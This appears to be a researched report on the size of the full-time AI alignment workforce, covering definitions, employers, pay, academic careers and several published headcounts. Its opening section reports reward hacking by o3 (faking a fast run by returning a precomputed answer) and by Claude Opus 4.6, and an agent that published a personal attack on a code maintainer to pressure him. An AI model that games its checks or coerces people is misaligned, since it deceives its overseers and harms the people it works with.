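# How many people work full time on AI alignment, who they are, and what naming it a national priority could change

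## Alignment research, its employers and how governments steer science

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Companies, charities, universities and a few governments employ the people who do it. Published counts of these people range from several hundred to a few thousand, depending mostly on who is included. Governments have begun to fund some of the work, which raises the question of whether naming alignment a national research priority would bring more academics and students into the field.

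### What alignment researchers study

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a small-scale example of the problem. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write code that would do a calculation quickly on a graphics chip. A scoring program would check the result and time the run. o3's code did no calculation. It found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out for comparison, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the run appeared almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no each time.

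Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not want. It was rare in o3 overall. METR found it in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on another set, where the model could read the whole scoring program. On one task, METR added instructions not to cheat, which made almost no difference.

The trouble starts in training, because developers cannot write down everything they want from a model and instead train it on a measure that stands in for what they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and automated tests stand in for working code. Training then strengthens whatever behavior raises the measure, including tricks. A model can also learn the wrong goal when the measure is good. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,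 Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was in the same spot in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Models have become far more capable since o3, but the problem persists. Rogero cites tests from early 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one set of tasks, though the studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often. Models also misbehave outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that offered code to a public programming library. When the human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to get him to reverse the decision.

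Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to "use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values, or norms". They say those humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. AI safety is the wider field of reducing serious harm from AI. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses, and place misalignment under malfunctions. A model that writes scam messages for a fraudster is doing what its user intends, so the harm comes from misuse. Safety also includes non-technical work on policy, governance and advocacy.

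In practice, individual teams combine alignment research with other work. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists defences against misuse and the possible welfare of AI models among the team's subjects, alongside core alignment topics such as supervising models that outperform their supervisors.

In the 2000s only a handful of people worked on AI alignment, mostly at the Singularity Institute in California (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Their work was largely philosophical and mathematical. Interest grew after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, turned many of the worries into questions that could be tested by experiment. OpenAI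 and DeepMind built safety teams around that time, and in 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Governments became involved later. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

### What the four kinds of employer offer

Alignment researchers work at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), non-profits, universities and government institutes. Pay varies widely between them. The non-academic figures below come from three job advertisements: Anthropic's, *Research Scientist* from the non-profit FAR.AI, and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* from the UK AI Security Institute. The academic figures are US medians from the Computing Research Association's (CRA) annual surveys of university computing departments: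 *Faculty Salaries* for staff and *Graduate Support* for doctoral students.

| Employer and post | Pay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment researcher or engineer | $350,000–$500,000 a year, plus equity |
| FAR.AI, *Research Scientist* | $120,000–$190,000 a year |
| UK AI Security Institute, most offers | £65,000–£145,000 a year, plus pension |
| US assistant professor of computing (CRA) | about $131,000 for nine months |
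| US postdoctoral researcher in computing (CRA) | about $66,500 for nine months |
| US doctoral research assistant in computing (CRA) | about $27,000 for nine months |

American professors can usually add summer pay from their grants. Even an assistant professor paid at the same rate for all three summer months would earn about $175,000, half the bottom of Anthropic's range. Some non-profits try to offer similar pay to the AI labs. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page.

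Frontier labs also have the most computing power and models that nobody outside has seen. A method that works there can go straight into a product. OpenAI's job listing *Researcher Alignment Science* includes integrating successful techniques into model training and deployment among the duties. Lab researchers give up some choice of subject and some control over publication. Anthropic puts its researchers on a few large joint efforts rather than smaller, more specific puzzles. OpenAI expects its alignment researchers to publish when the results advance the wider science, so other results may remain internal.

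Professors can choose their research questions and publish what they find, but they often lack the computing power to do the research. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, cite a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that academics can be formally free to study the systems that matter most yet lack the resources to do so. This shortage most limits research on the largest models. Theory needs almost no computing power, and much experimental alignment work uses small models or models that anyone can download.

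Non-profits fall somewhere in between, and their access to models depends on what they can negotiate. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk assessment in early 2026, along with unpublished information on how the companies used them. Such access is unusual and requires the companies' consent.

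The British government's AI Security Institute promises recruits access to several companies' models before release, ample computing power, opportunities to publish and freedom from product pressure, a combination that is hard to find elsewhere. In return, they accept security vetting, three days a week in the office and a salary well below a frontier lab's. They also work to a government's agenda, so they have less freedom than a professor.

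### How an academic career works

An academic career starts with a doctorate, and students need an income while they earn it. Universities nearly always pay the stipends of teaching assistants. Research assistants are paid to work on a research project, often with money from outside the university. CRA counted 9,207 research assistants in the US departments that answered its 2025 survey, and outside grants paid for about 60% of them.

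Those grants belong to the principal investigator, the academic who leads the research group, wins its funding and supervises its students. A grant pays for the work described in its proposal, so research assistants funded by a grant to study faster databases work on that. A student who would rather study alignment can look for a fellowship, which isn't tied to a supervisor's project, but only about 1,200 of the nearly 18,700 supported doctoral students in CRA's survey held full fellowships. Even students with fellowships or teaching posts need a supervisor who knows the subject well enough to judge their work, help publish it and write a convincing reference. Several students can therefore follow a principal investigator who moves into alignment, but a student has little chance of starting in a department where none has made that move.

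After the doctorate, researchers take one or more temporary postdoctoral posts, and a minority then become assistant professors. These jobs are scarce. The US departments that reported new staff salaries to CRA in 2025 had hired 259 assistant professors in total. Hiring committees consider papers in leading conferences and journals, references, and whether the candidate's subject fills a gap in the department. An American assistant professor has roughly six years to earn tenure, which makes the post permanent, and loses the job if the department decides against it. The decision depends on publications, teaching, the opinions of outside experts and, at most research universities, grants.

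Allen and Taufer, both professors, argue that this last criterion shapes what people study, because faculty whose promotion depends on funding may reasonably pursue what is fundable over what they think is most important. Grants have also become harder to win. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of American university computing research, funded 26% of proposals before the 2025 financial year and 19% that year. At 19%, researchers write about five proposals, on average, for each one that succeeds. Allen and Taufer draw partly on their own experience and say that the effect still needs measuring, so their essay is better evidence that the incentive exists than of how strong it is.

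Researchers also lose time, output and reputation when they move to a new subject. Someone with ten papers on computer vision is known to reviewers in the field, has students trained in its methods and has a record to show a grant panel. In alignment the same person starts with much less of this and, if untenured, has limited time to rebuild it before the tenure review. A full professor can get through a slow year or two, but may have students whose theses and stipends depend on the old subject.

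### How governments steer research

Governments rarely tell a professor what to study. They change what money, jobs and machines are on offer, and researchers adapt.

Governments usually steer science through their budgets. A legislature gives money to a funding agency, which divides it among programmes. Each programme issues a call for proposals that sets out the subject, the size of the grants and the deadline. Other researchers rank the proposals, and the agency pays the winners' universities. The principal investigators then hire students and postdocs. Some calls are open to any subject within a discipline, but governments steer research most directly through calls with earmarked funding, which researchers may spend only on the named subject.

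Alignment already has a funding call of this kind, the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute leads the fund, which is worth over £27 million and whose backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The backers describe expanding the field as "a shared international priority". In 2025 the fund awarded grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. The AI Security Institute can add cloud computing and credits for commercial models, which removes part of academics' disadvantage.

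The fund is small beside what governments spend on AI for other purposes. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a single call for proposals worth $293 million for the use of AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer point out that short deadlines favour institutions that already have teams and administrators. A short deadline for alignment proposals would presumably favour groups already in the field and attract fewer newcomers.

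A government can also employ researchers itself, as Britain does through its institute, or supply computing power. The NSF's pilot for a National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time they could not otherwise afford, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Governments also publish lists of priority subjects, some with funding and some without. Allen and Taufer worry that universities respond to such lists by concentrating their hiring, graduate courses and equipment on the favoured subjects, which they see as a danger to the breadth of computing research. Anyone who wants more alignment researchers would want alignment on the list in order to get that response.

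### Why people argue about the size of the field

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers. People build their own counts, and they do so for different ends.

Many people want to show that the field is neglected. According to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous blog post, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued in March 2026 that investment in safety jobs at AI companies looked like a "rounding error" next to spending on more powerful systems. Her comparison concerns safety in general rather than alignment specifically, and a low figure alone doesn't show how much an additional researcher would achieve.

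Funders, such as a government planning a large alignment programme, need to know how many people could apply for grants, review proposals and supervise students. Career advisers also use the count, because the case for entering a field is stronger when few people work in it, provided it has jobs for newcomers.

Much of the disagreement is over units. Headcount is the number of people, however much of their time they spend on the work. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so a professor who spends a fifth of the week on alignment and three students who spend all of it have a headcount of four but count as 3.2 FTE. Both units capture less of the work than they once did, because AI systems now do some of it. The AI Security Institute, for example, requires applicants to be able to direct AI agents and check what they produce.

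The rest of the disagreement is over whom to count. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) gave a count for each organisation, which readers went through line by line. One objected that the Future of Life Institute did more policy and field-building than research and listed only about two researchers. The same reader wrote that, of five people listed at a Cambridge centre, one had already been counted at another institute and another did not seem to work on safety. Each correction changed the total by a person or two, but the field is so small that a few dozen corrections would change it noticeably.

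## Who counts as a full-time alignment researcher

A full-time alignment researcher is someone whose main job is research on alignment. This excludes an operations manager who works full time at a safety non-profit but does no research. It also excludes a lab employee who reviews flagged chats for signs of fraud, because that is full-time safety work on misuse rather than alignment, and a professor who does first-rate alignment research but only one day a week.

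Alignment research includes a lot of engineering, because experiments on AI models consist largely of code. McAleese's 2022 count used "researcher" for scientists, engineers and analysts, and Anthropic advertises for alignment engineers and scientists in a single posting. The more useful distinction is between people who are trying to find something out and people who run or support an existing system.

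"Full time" is hard to apply to professors because they also teach. Hardly any would qualify if teaching counted against them, so it is fairer to ask what share of their research time goes to alignment.

The hardest part of deciding who qualifies is judging whether a person's research is about alignment. People who count the field rarely make that judgment for each person, and instead use signs that are easier to observe.

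### Four tests and what they miss

The easiest sign to check is the employer's stated mission. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. As in 2022, readers checked the entries and found both overcounts and undercounts. McAleese had listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there replied that the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on the risks of very powerful AI. McAleese had also listed 10 FTEs at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a researcher estimated 18.

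It is also hard to tell from an employer's mission which part of safety its staff work on. When a reader asked whether the count covered only misalignment, McAleese answered that the technical organisations also work on security, misuse and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). So even a perfect version of this list would include technical safety staff who don't work on alignment.

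Another approach is to count researchers by how they describe themselves. McAleese found 45 Google Scholar profiles with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, and took this as evidence that the field had grown. It probably had, but a tag is easy to add, so some of those people may have been doing the same work in 2022 under another heading. This approach also misses people who use different words for the same work. *Methodology*, a page that explains how a yearly survey of technical AI safety finds its papers, notes that some academics write about "steerability" where others would write "alignment".

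Publications give firmer evidence of what someone has worked on, but they are a poor guide to how much of their time it takes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 9,634 authors whose relevant papers were all about safety. Only 1,233 of these, about 13%, had written more than one such paper. Many of the rest were presumably students on a first project, or specialists who had helped with a single experiment. An engineer at a frontier lab can also spend years on alignment and publish nothing, because the employer keeps the results internal.

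That leaves the share of working time, which is what "full time" literally refers to. Outsiders can't see it. McAleese had to guess what fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff focused on AI safety, and accepted that some of the guesses might be too high. A survey could ask researchers directly, but two people who do the same work each week might give different answers if only one counts interpretability (the study of how models work internally) as alignment.

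### Researchers who do the work under another name

The most important objection to McAleese's 2025 count came from the researcher at the Berkeley centre, who wrote that the figure was "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". The researcher thought it probably understated the field by a wide margin, because much safety work happens in places that don't describe themselves that way. The researcher could vouch for this in academic technical research and expected it to be true elsewhere. The count also includes some staff at safety organisations who do other things, but the researcher thought this overcount was smaller than the undercount.

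McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who considers themselves a language model researcher and divides their time between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods. The count would leave that person out, so McAleese suggested adding an "other" category. The critic then pointed out that the count may also miss people who work more or less entirely on safety but don't use the label or belong to a safety organisation. McAleese's next reply explained how he had collected the data but did not address that point.

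The distinction between researchers who split their time and specialists who don't carry the alignment label matters for any plan to recruit academics. A researcher who splits their time counts as a fraction of an FTE but not as a full-time person. An unlabelled specialist counts as one person on both measures, and is likely to be at a university, where people can work on safety without joining a safety organisation. The critic did not estimate how many such specialists there are, but suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and American "responsible AI" centres.

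Some researchers may avoid the label. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that public discussion has tied AI safety too closely to existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who want AI to be safe but doubt that it poses such a risk may feel that the field isn't for them. In support, they reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of practical safety work on current systems.

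Their review also shows how quickly the category can expand. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that perform badly when some of the training labels are wrong. This is useful reliability research, and the reviewers kept only papers with a stated need for safe AI, but a classifier that mistakes a blurred cat for a dog does not have the wrong goal. Counting everyone who works on noisy data would add a great many people who aren't called alignment researchers, while far fewer such people do work that helps to discover or correct a model's goals, and they are harder to find.

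### Where studies of papers draw the line

ETO's *How we define AI safety* sets out rules for classifying papers in a research database run with analysts from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. ETO counts a paper if it focuses on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world without harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment and bias, but not general improvements in accuracy or efficiency. Papers are less likely to qualify if they are about public policy or if their main contribution is to define questions for future research. The latter rule would probably exclude even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

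Roytburg and Miller instead classified papers by their main topic. They started with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords caught about 91% of the real safety papers but also let through 41% of the papers they should have rejected. The list included words such as "testing" and "validation", which may partly explain the false matches. They therefore used a language model to identify each paper's main topic from its title and abstract. A method to make chatbots produce less harmful content counted as safety, but protection against conventional hacking did not. This second filter cut nearly 12,000 papers to 6,442.

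ETO would classify a study of how hiring software discriminates against women as safety research, while Roytburg and Miller would classify it as ethics research. Roytburg and Miller use "alignment" to cover both fields, so by their definition the researchers who ran the study would be alignment researchers. Few people who count the alignment workforce would include them.

Even with fixed rules, the people who publish most are the hardest to classify. In Roytburg and Miller's data, about half of the authors with two or more papers used both safety and ethics terms. This is partly an artefact of the method, because a single stray keyword is enough to make an author "mixed" and prolific authors have more chances to use one. But safety and ethics research also overlap in subject matter. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers and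 found both fields working on interpretability, jailbreaks and ways for models to learn human preferences.

They also found safety papers harder to collect than ethics papers. AI ethics has two established conferences, but AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended their earlier review with papers from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. A paper could therefore enter the safety half partly because of who had written it. The yearly survey behind *Methodology* similarly combines keyword searches with all the papers of about 120 known safety researchers. Its compilers warn that leaving someone out is not strong evidence that their work is irrelevant. Both methods favour people the field already recognises, and could easily miss a professor who moved into alignment from another subject last year.

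### Work that improves both safety and capability

People disagree about whether research that makes models both safer and more capable should count as alignment work. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. The resulting model follows instructions better and is also a better product.

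Full-time alignment researchers are hard to count partly because of how alignment is defined. *Alignment and capabilities*, a short forum post, notes that if alignment means doing what the programmer intends, a chess program that wins more games is both better aligned and more capable. The definition from Bengio and colleagues avoids this overlap because it concerns how a system uses the capabilities it has, so a program that tries to win is aligned even if it plays badly. RLHF is still hard to classify, because changing what a model tends to do also changes how much useful work people can get out of it.

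The best reason to count commercially valuable safety research is that companies will use it. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, by the software company AE Studio, builds on the idea of an "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. When a safety technique improves performance, the tax is negative, and competition pushes companies to adopt the technique. Companies may not use a method that makes models slow and unhelpful, even if it is brilliant. On this view, excluding research because it has commercial value would leave out much of the work most likely to affect real systems.

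Supporters add that the side effects on general capability are small. In late 2026, commenters on the post *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* debated plans to make AI better at the skills alignment research needs, such as philosophical reasoning. One argued that AI companies already push so hard on general capability that a few safety researchers can add little to it, but may add a lot in an area the companies neglect. For example, teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few speakers, would make it much better at Ainu but not at much else.

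The post takes the opposite view. Current models struggle with alignment research partly because they reason poorly about messy conceptual questions and are unreliable when there is no answer to check against. Those weaknesses also hold them back in ordinary AI research, so fixing them could speed up AI progress and leave less time to prepare. The post's example is the instruction to "think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get better answers but helped lead to today's reasoning models. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch went further in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, arguing that advances in alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning they bring powerful AI sooner. Critch thinks even interpretability does this, because developers who understand their models can improve them faster.

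Critch may be right that nearly all alignment research speeds up AI, but then a rule that excluded work with that effect would leave almost nobody to count. The stronger reason to leave out commercial work is that companies would pay for it anyway, because they need models that customers like and will hire as many people as that takes. Counting those people would make the field look well staffed while problems with no commercial payoff went unstudied.

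*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) concedes that there is no standard way to separate alignment from capability, and proposes deciding by measurement rather than argument. It describes a fund that would pay for a project only if the correlation between its results and general capability fell below a threshold. This test could work for a project that produces benchmark scores, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a theoretical paper. It also would not settle whether someone who works on several projects counts as a full-time alignment researcher.

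A more practical test is what the researcher must show to succeed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which tries to improve average performance, with alignment research, which has to limit the worst that a system might do. Most product teams would count a model that behaves well in 999 cases out of 1,000 as a success, but an alignment researcher wants to understand the remaining case and whether someone could cause it on purpose. By this test, an engineer who raises average user ratings is doing product work, and one who investigates whether the same training teaches a model to flatter or deceive its users is doing alignment research, even if the work also makes the model more capable. The test is less helpful when one person does both in the same week, which is probably common at frontier labs.

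A forum user called TW123 suspects that the dispute over who counts as an alignment researcher is often really about whether a well-paid lab employee deserves credit for doing good. Counting researchers doesn't require answering that question.

### Three definitions and seven hard cases

When people talk about the size of the field, they usually have one of three definitions in mind. Under the narrow definition, an alignment researcher holds a research post lasting at least a year, spends at least four-fifths of their research time on making AI systems pursue intended goals or on detecting when they do not, and states that as the purpose of the work. The four-fifths threshold is arbitrary, but it leaves room for a side project.

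The middle definition keeps the four-fifths requirement but drops the requirements for a stated purpose and a minimum job length. It covers technical research into whether AI systems behave as intended, including under attack, whatever the researcher or employer calls it.

The wide definition includes anyone who spends a substantial part of their paid work on reducing serious harm from AI, and the people who support them. It covers the whole AI safety workforce, including policy staff and people who work part time.

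| Person | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trains a commercial model on human preferences | No | No, unless the main task is to study how the training goes wrong | Only if reducing harm is a substantial part of the job |
| Interpretability doctoral student who never says "safety" | No | Yes, if the work could reveal unintended behaviour | Yes, on the same condition |
| Academic who studies jailbreaks | No | Yes | Yes |
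| Professor with one student on alignment | Student only | Student only | Student, and the professor if supervision takes up enough time |
| Lab employee who screens for misuse | No | No, unless the job is to develop new detection methods | Yes |
| Three-month fellow | No | Yes, for three months | Yes, for three months |
| Operations manager at a safety non-profit | No | No | Yes |

The total depends most on whether commercial engineers are counted. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the yearly survey mentioned above, puts the industry teams that refine models after their initial training at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", not far short of McAleese's figure for all technical safety work. The survey calls this effort "leaderless and unselfconscious". Most of these engineers are improving a product, so a count that includes them all doesn't measure how many researchers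 set out to solve alignment.

Jailbreaks are a borderline case because a jailbroken model does what its user wants but not what its developer intended. Whether that is an alignment failure depends on whose intentions come first. The middle definition includes jailbreak research because the techniques overlap. A method that reveals how a model can be talked out of its rules may also reveal when it would abandon them unprompted. The Shallow review sets misuse aside as a subject, yet its web version, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, has an entry for filters and monitors that block jailbreaks and harmful requests. Building a better filter counts as research, but reading the chats it flags does not, though that work is skilled and necessary.

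Totals that include fellows depend on the time of year, so a count taken in the middle of a summer programme would differ from one taken in January. McAleese lists MATS, a training programme for new researchers, at 20 FTEs, which could mean 20 people who stay all year or 80 who each come for three months. Under the middle definition, a three-month fellow adds a quarter of an FTE to the year's total.

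The middle definition is the most useful for judging whether a government has drawn academics into alignment. Under the narrow definition, an interpretability professor who started mentioning alignment in grant proposals would be counted as a new recruit, even if their research had not changed. The middle definition would already have included that professor, so the total would rise only when someone took up work they had not been doing before.

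## How many full-time alignment researchers there are

Nobody appears to have counted alignment researchers under any of these three definitions. Published figures cover other groups, such as technical AI safety staff, safety employees at a few companies, or everyone who works on risks from AI. The most complete attempt at a count is still McAleese's list of organisations, which he compiled in 2022 and again in September 2025.

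### McAleese's two counts

In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety research and about 100 on non-technical research. He estimated that DeepMind and OpenAI each had only about ten technical safety researchers. About 80 of the technical researchers were independents, trainees or academics outside the organisations on his list. He found them by looking up everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. He trusted staff web pages most, then what employees told him, and otherwise used publications and LinkedIn.

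*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* raised the estimate to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". The technical total is the sum of about 70 such guesses, most between 1 and 20. If he guessed too high for some groups and too low for others, the errors partly cancel, but every group he missed makes the total too low.

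The post gives three totals for technical staff: 604, 629 and 645. The rows of the table add up to 629 FTEs, and subtracting the 25 at three organisations marked as closed in 2024 leaves 604. The 645 printed under the table doesn't match its rows and is probably left over from an earlier version, which listed Apart Research twice.

A more important problem is that the 2025 list has no equivalent of the 80 people outside organisations, and has separate entries for just two individuals. If there were still 80 such people in 2025, the technical total would be closer to 680, though some of the original 80 may since have joined groups on the list.

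### Whether the 2025 count is too low

One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep going up. His 2022 data implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 data implied more than 100. The reader suggested that each new edition adds people who had already been in the field for years. If the pattern continues, the true figure for 2025 was 50 to 100% higher than the count, or between about 900 and 1,200.

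McAleese explained that he had added organisations, which supports the reader's point, and had also changed how he estimated past staff numbers. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. In 2025 he used each organisation's present staff number for every year since it started, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in the data from 2010, the year the company began. Another reader, who remembered the field in 2015, thought that at most 30 people were doing this research then. The new data gave about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high.

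Much of the upward revision therefore comes from the new assumption and is weak evidence of how many people he missed in 2025. His 2022 count is a fairer comparison. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 have 386 FTEs, 29% more than the 300 he counted that year, and part of that difference must be people hired since. His past revisions give some reason to think the 2025 count is low, but not by as much as 50 to 100%.

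The individual entries provide better evidence. One reader believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 on the list. Another was surprised by how few researchers were listed at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese replied that he had inferred team sizes from the labs' research agendas and publications, and might have underestimated companies that were growing quickly. He also accepted that he might have left out many lab staff who sometimes work on safety. Omitting them and the academics who do safety research under other names could have caused a large undercount.

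### Safety staff at four companies

Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a news digest's summary of her March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. They made up about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Olson called her figures a "rough estimate".

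Mentat gives reported figures of about 200 alignment researchers at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's total includes both groups, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

| Company | McAleese, September 2025 | Olson, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 70 | about 170 |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 85 | about 373 |

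A simple way to combine the two counts is to use Olson's figure for the labs and McAleese's figures for every other employer. Replacing McAleese's 85 for the labs with Olson's 373 raises the total from 604 to 892, or about 890.

Growth during the six months between the two counts explains only a little of the gap. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites estimates from the data company Zeki that research and engineering staff have grown by 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. If the safety teams had grown at the same rates, McAleese's 85 would have become about 118 by March 2026, still 255 short of Olson's figure.

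Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the definitions. McAleese counted teams that work full time on technical safety research or interpretability. Mentat points out that Olson's count leaves "safety" undefined, and that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust-and-safety work and policy are different jobs. McAleese would put policy staff in his non-technical list, which has another ten people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He would probably leave out most trust-and-safety staff altogether, because they usually enforce rules against misuse.

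OpenAI accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap. The figure of 200 probably includes several kinds of safety work, since McAleese is unlikely to have missed more than nine in ten of the company's alignment researchers. Using 15 for OpenAI and the higher figures for the other two labs gives a total of about 700 for technical safety. The true number at OpenAI is very likely between 15 and 200, so 700 and 890 are reasonable bounds for this part of the calculation.

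The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, not just researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 12% of open jobs at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related roles were the largest group at both. Vacancies can differ a lot from the existing workforce, but they suggest that most people at these companies are not researchers. If a company has 1,000 employees, including 150 researchers, 34 of whom work on safety, then safety researchers make up 3.4% of its staff but 23% of its researchers. The share of researchers is a better measure of how seriously a lab takes the research problem, but Olson's figures don't provide it.

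### Career advisers' estimates

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has published three estimates, each for a different group. The first, in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, is that roughly 1,000 people work on alignment and control. Control here means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are wrong, for example by monitoring what they do. Of the published estimates, this one comes closest to the narrow definition, but 80,000 Hours doesn't explain in the guide how it arrived at the number.

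80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives the second estimate, that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence. That group includes people who work on policy and on the misuse of AI to seize power or make weapons. The article starts from McAleese's total of 1,100 and argues that it is probably too low, because it covers only organisations that openly brand themselves as working on AI safety. Since the second estimate is an adjustment of McAleese's count, it doesn't independently support that count.

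The broadest figure, from 80,000 Hours' list of priority problems, is fewer than 10,000 people worldwide working to reduce risks from AI.

These three figures are consistent, since each group could be a subset of the next. They are informed guesses from people at 80,000 Hours who talk to many employers and job seekers. The organisation has been frank about how uncertain such guesses are, and gave its 2022 estimate of 300 people a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. It has since revised the published count upward, even though career advisers have a reason to prefer low numbers.

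### Counts from papers

Counting people who publish safety papers provides a check that doesn't depend on a list of employers. Roytburg and Miller counted 1,233 authors who had each written more than one paper, all about safety. That is about twice McAleese's technical total.

The figure of 1,233 could be too high or too low as a count of the workforce. It could be too high because the papers go back to 2020, so some of these people will have moved to other subjects or left research, and publishing two papers in six years doesn't show that someone worked on safety full time. It could be too low because it excludes lab researchers who don't publish and everyone whose work matched both safety and ethics keywords. About half of all authors with two or more papers were in that mixed group, so it was at least as large as the group of 1,233. Together, the two groups include at least 2,500 people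 who have published repeatedly and touched on safety, although some qualify only because of a stray keyword.

Any count of authors depends heavily on how many papers someone must have written to be included. McAleese found the same thing in 2022, when he fitted a curve to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum. The number of people with *x* posts was roughly 80 divided by *x* to the power 2.3, which gives 80 people with one post, about 16 with two and about 6 with three. Requiring three posts instead of one would reduce the count of researchers to a small fraction.

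Papers are an even worse guide to staffing inside the labs. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 from Anthropic and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. But readers pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its alignment work on a separate website, which Finke's program had not searched. One also noted that frontier labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If a lab publishes most of its safety research but little of its capability research, its safety team will look much larger than it is. Finke accepted the first criticism and planned a second version, but searching more websites would not turn up unpublished capability research.

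### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted a curve to his list and found that technical FTEs had grown by 21% a year. That rate depends on his assumption that each organisation has had its present number of staff for its whole life, which means his total can rise only when a new organisation appears. When Anthropic hires ten more alignment researchers, he counts them as if they had been there since 2021.

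The three calculations below all end with the 604 FTEs of 2025 and differ only in the assumed headcount for 2022.

| Assumption about 2022 | FTEs in 2022 | Growth a year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation already had its 2025 staff | 386 | 16% |
| McAleese's count made in 2022 was right | about 300 | 26% |
| Each organisation began with one person and grew steadily | about 160 | 56% |

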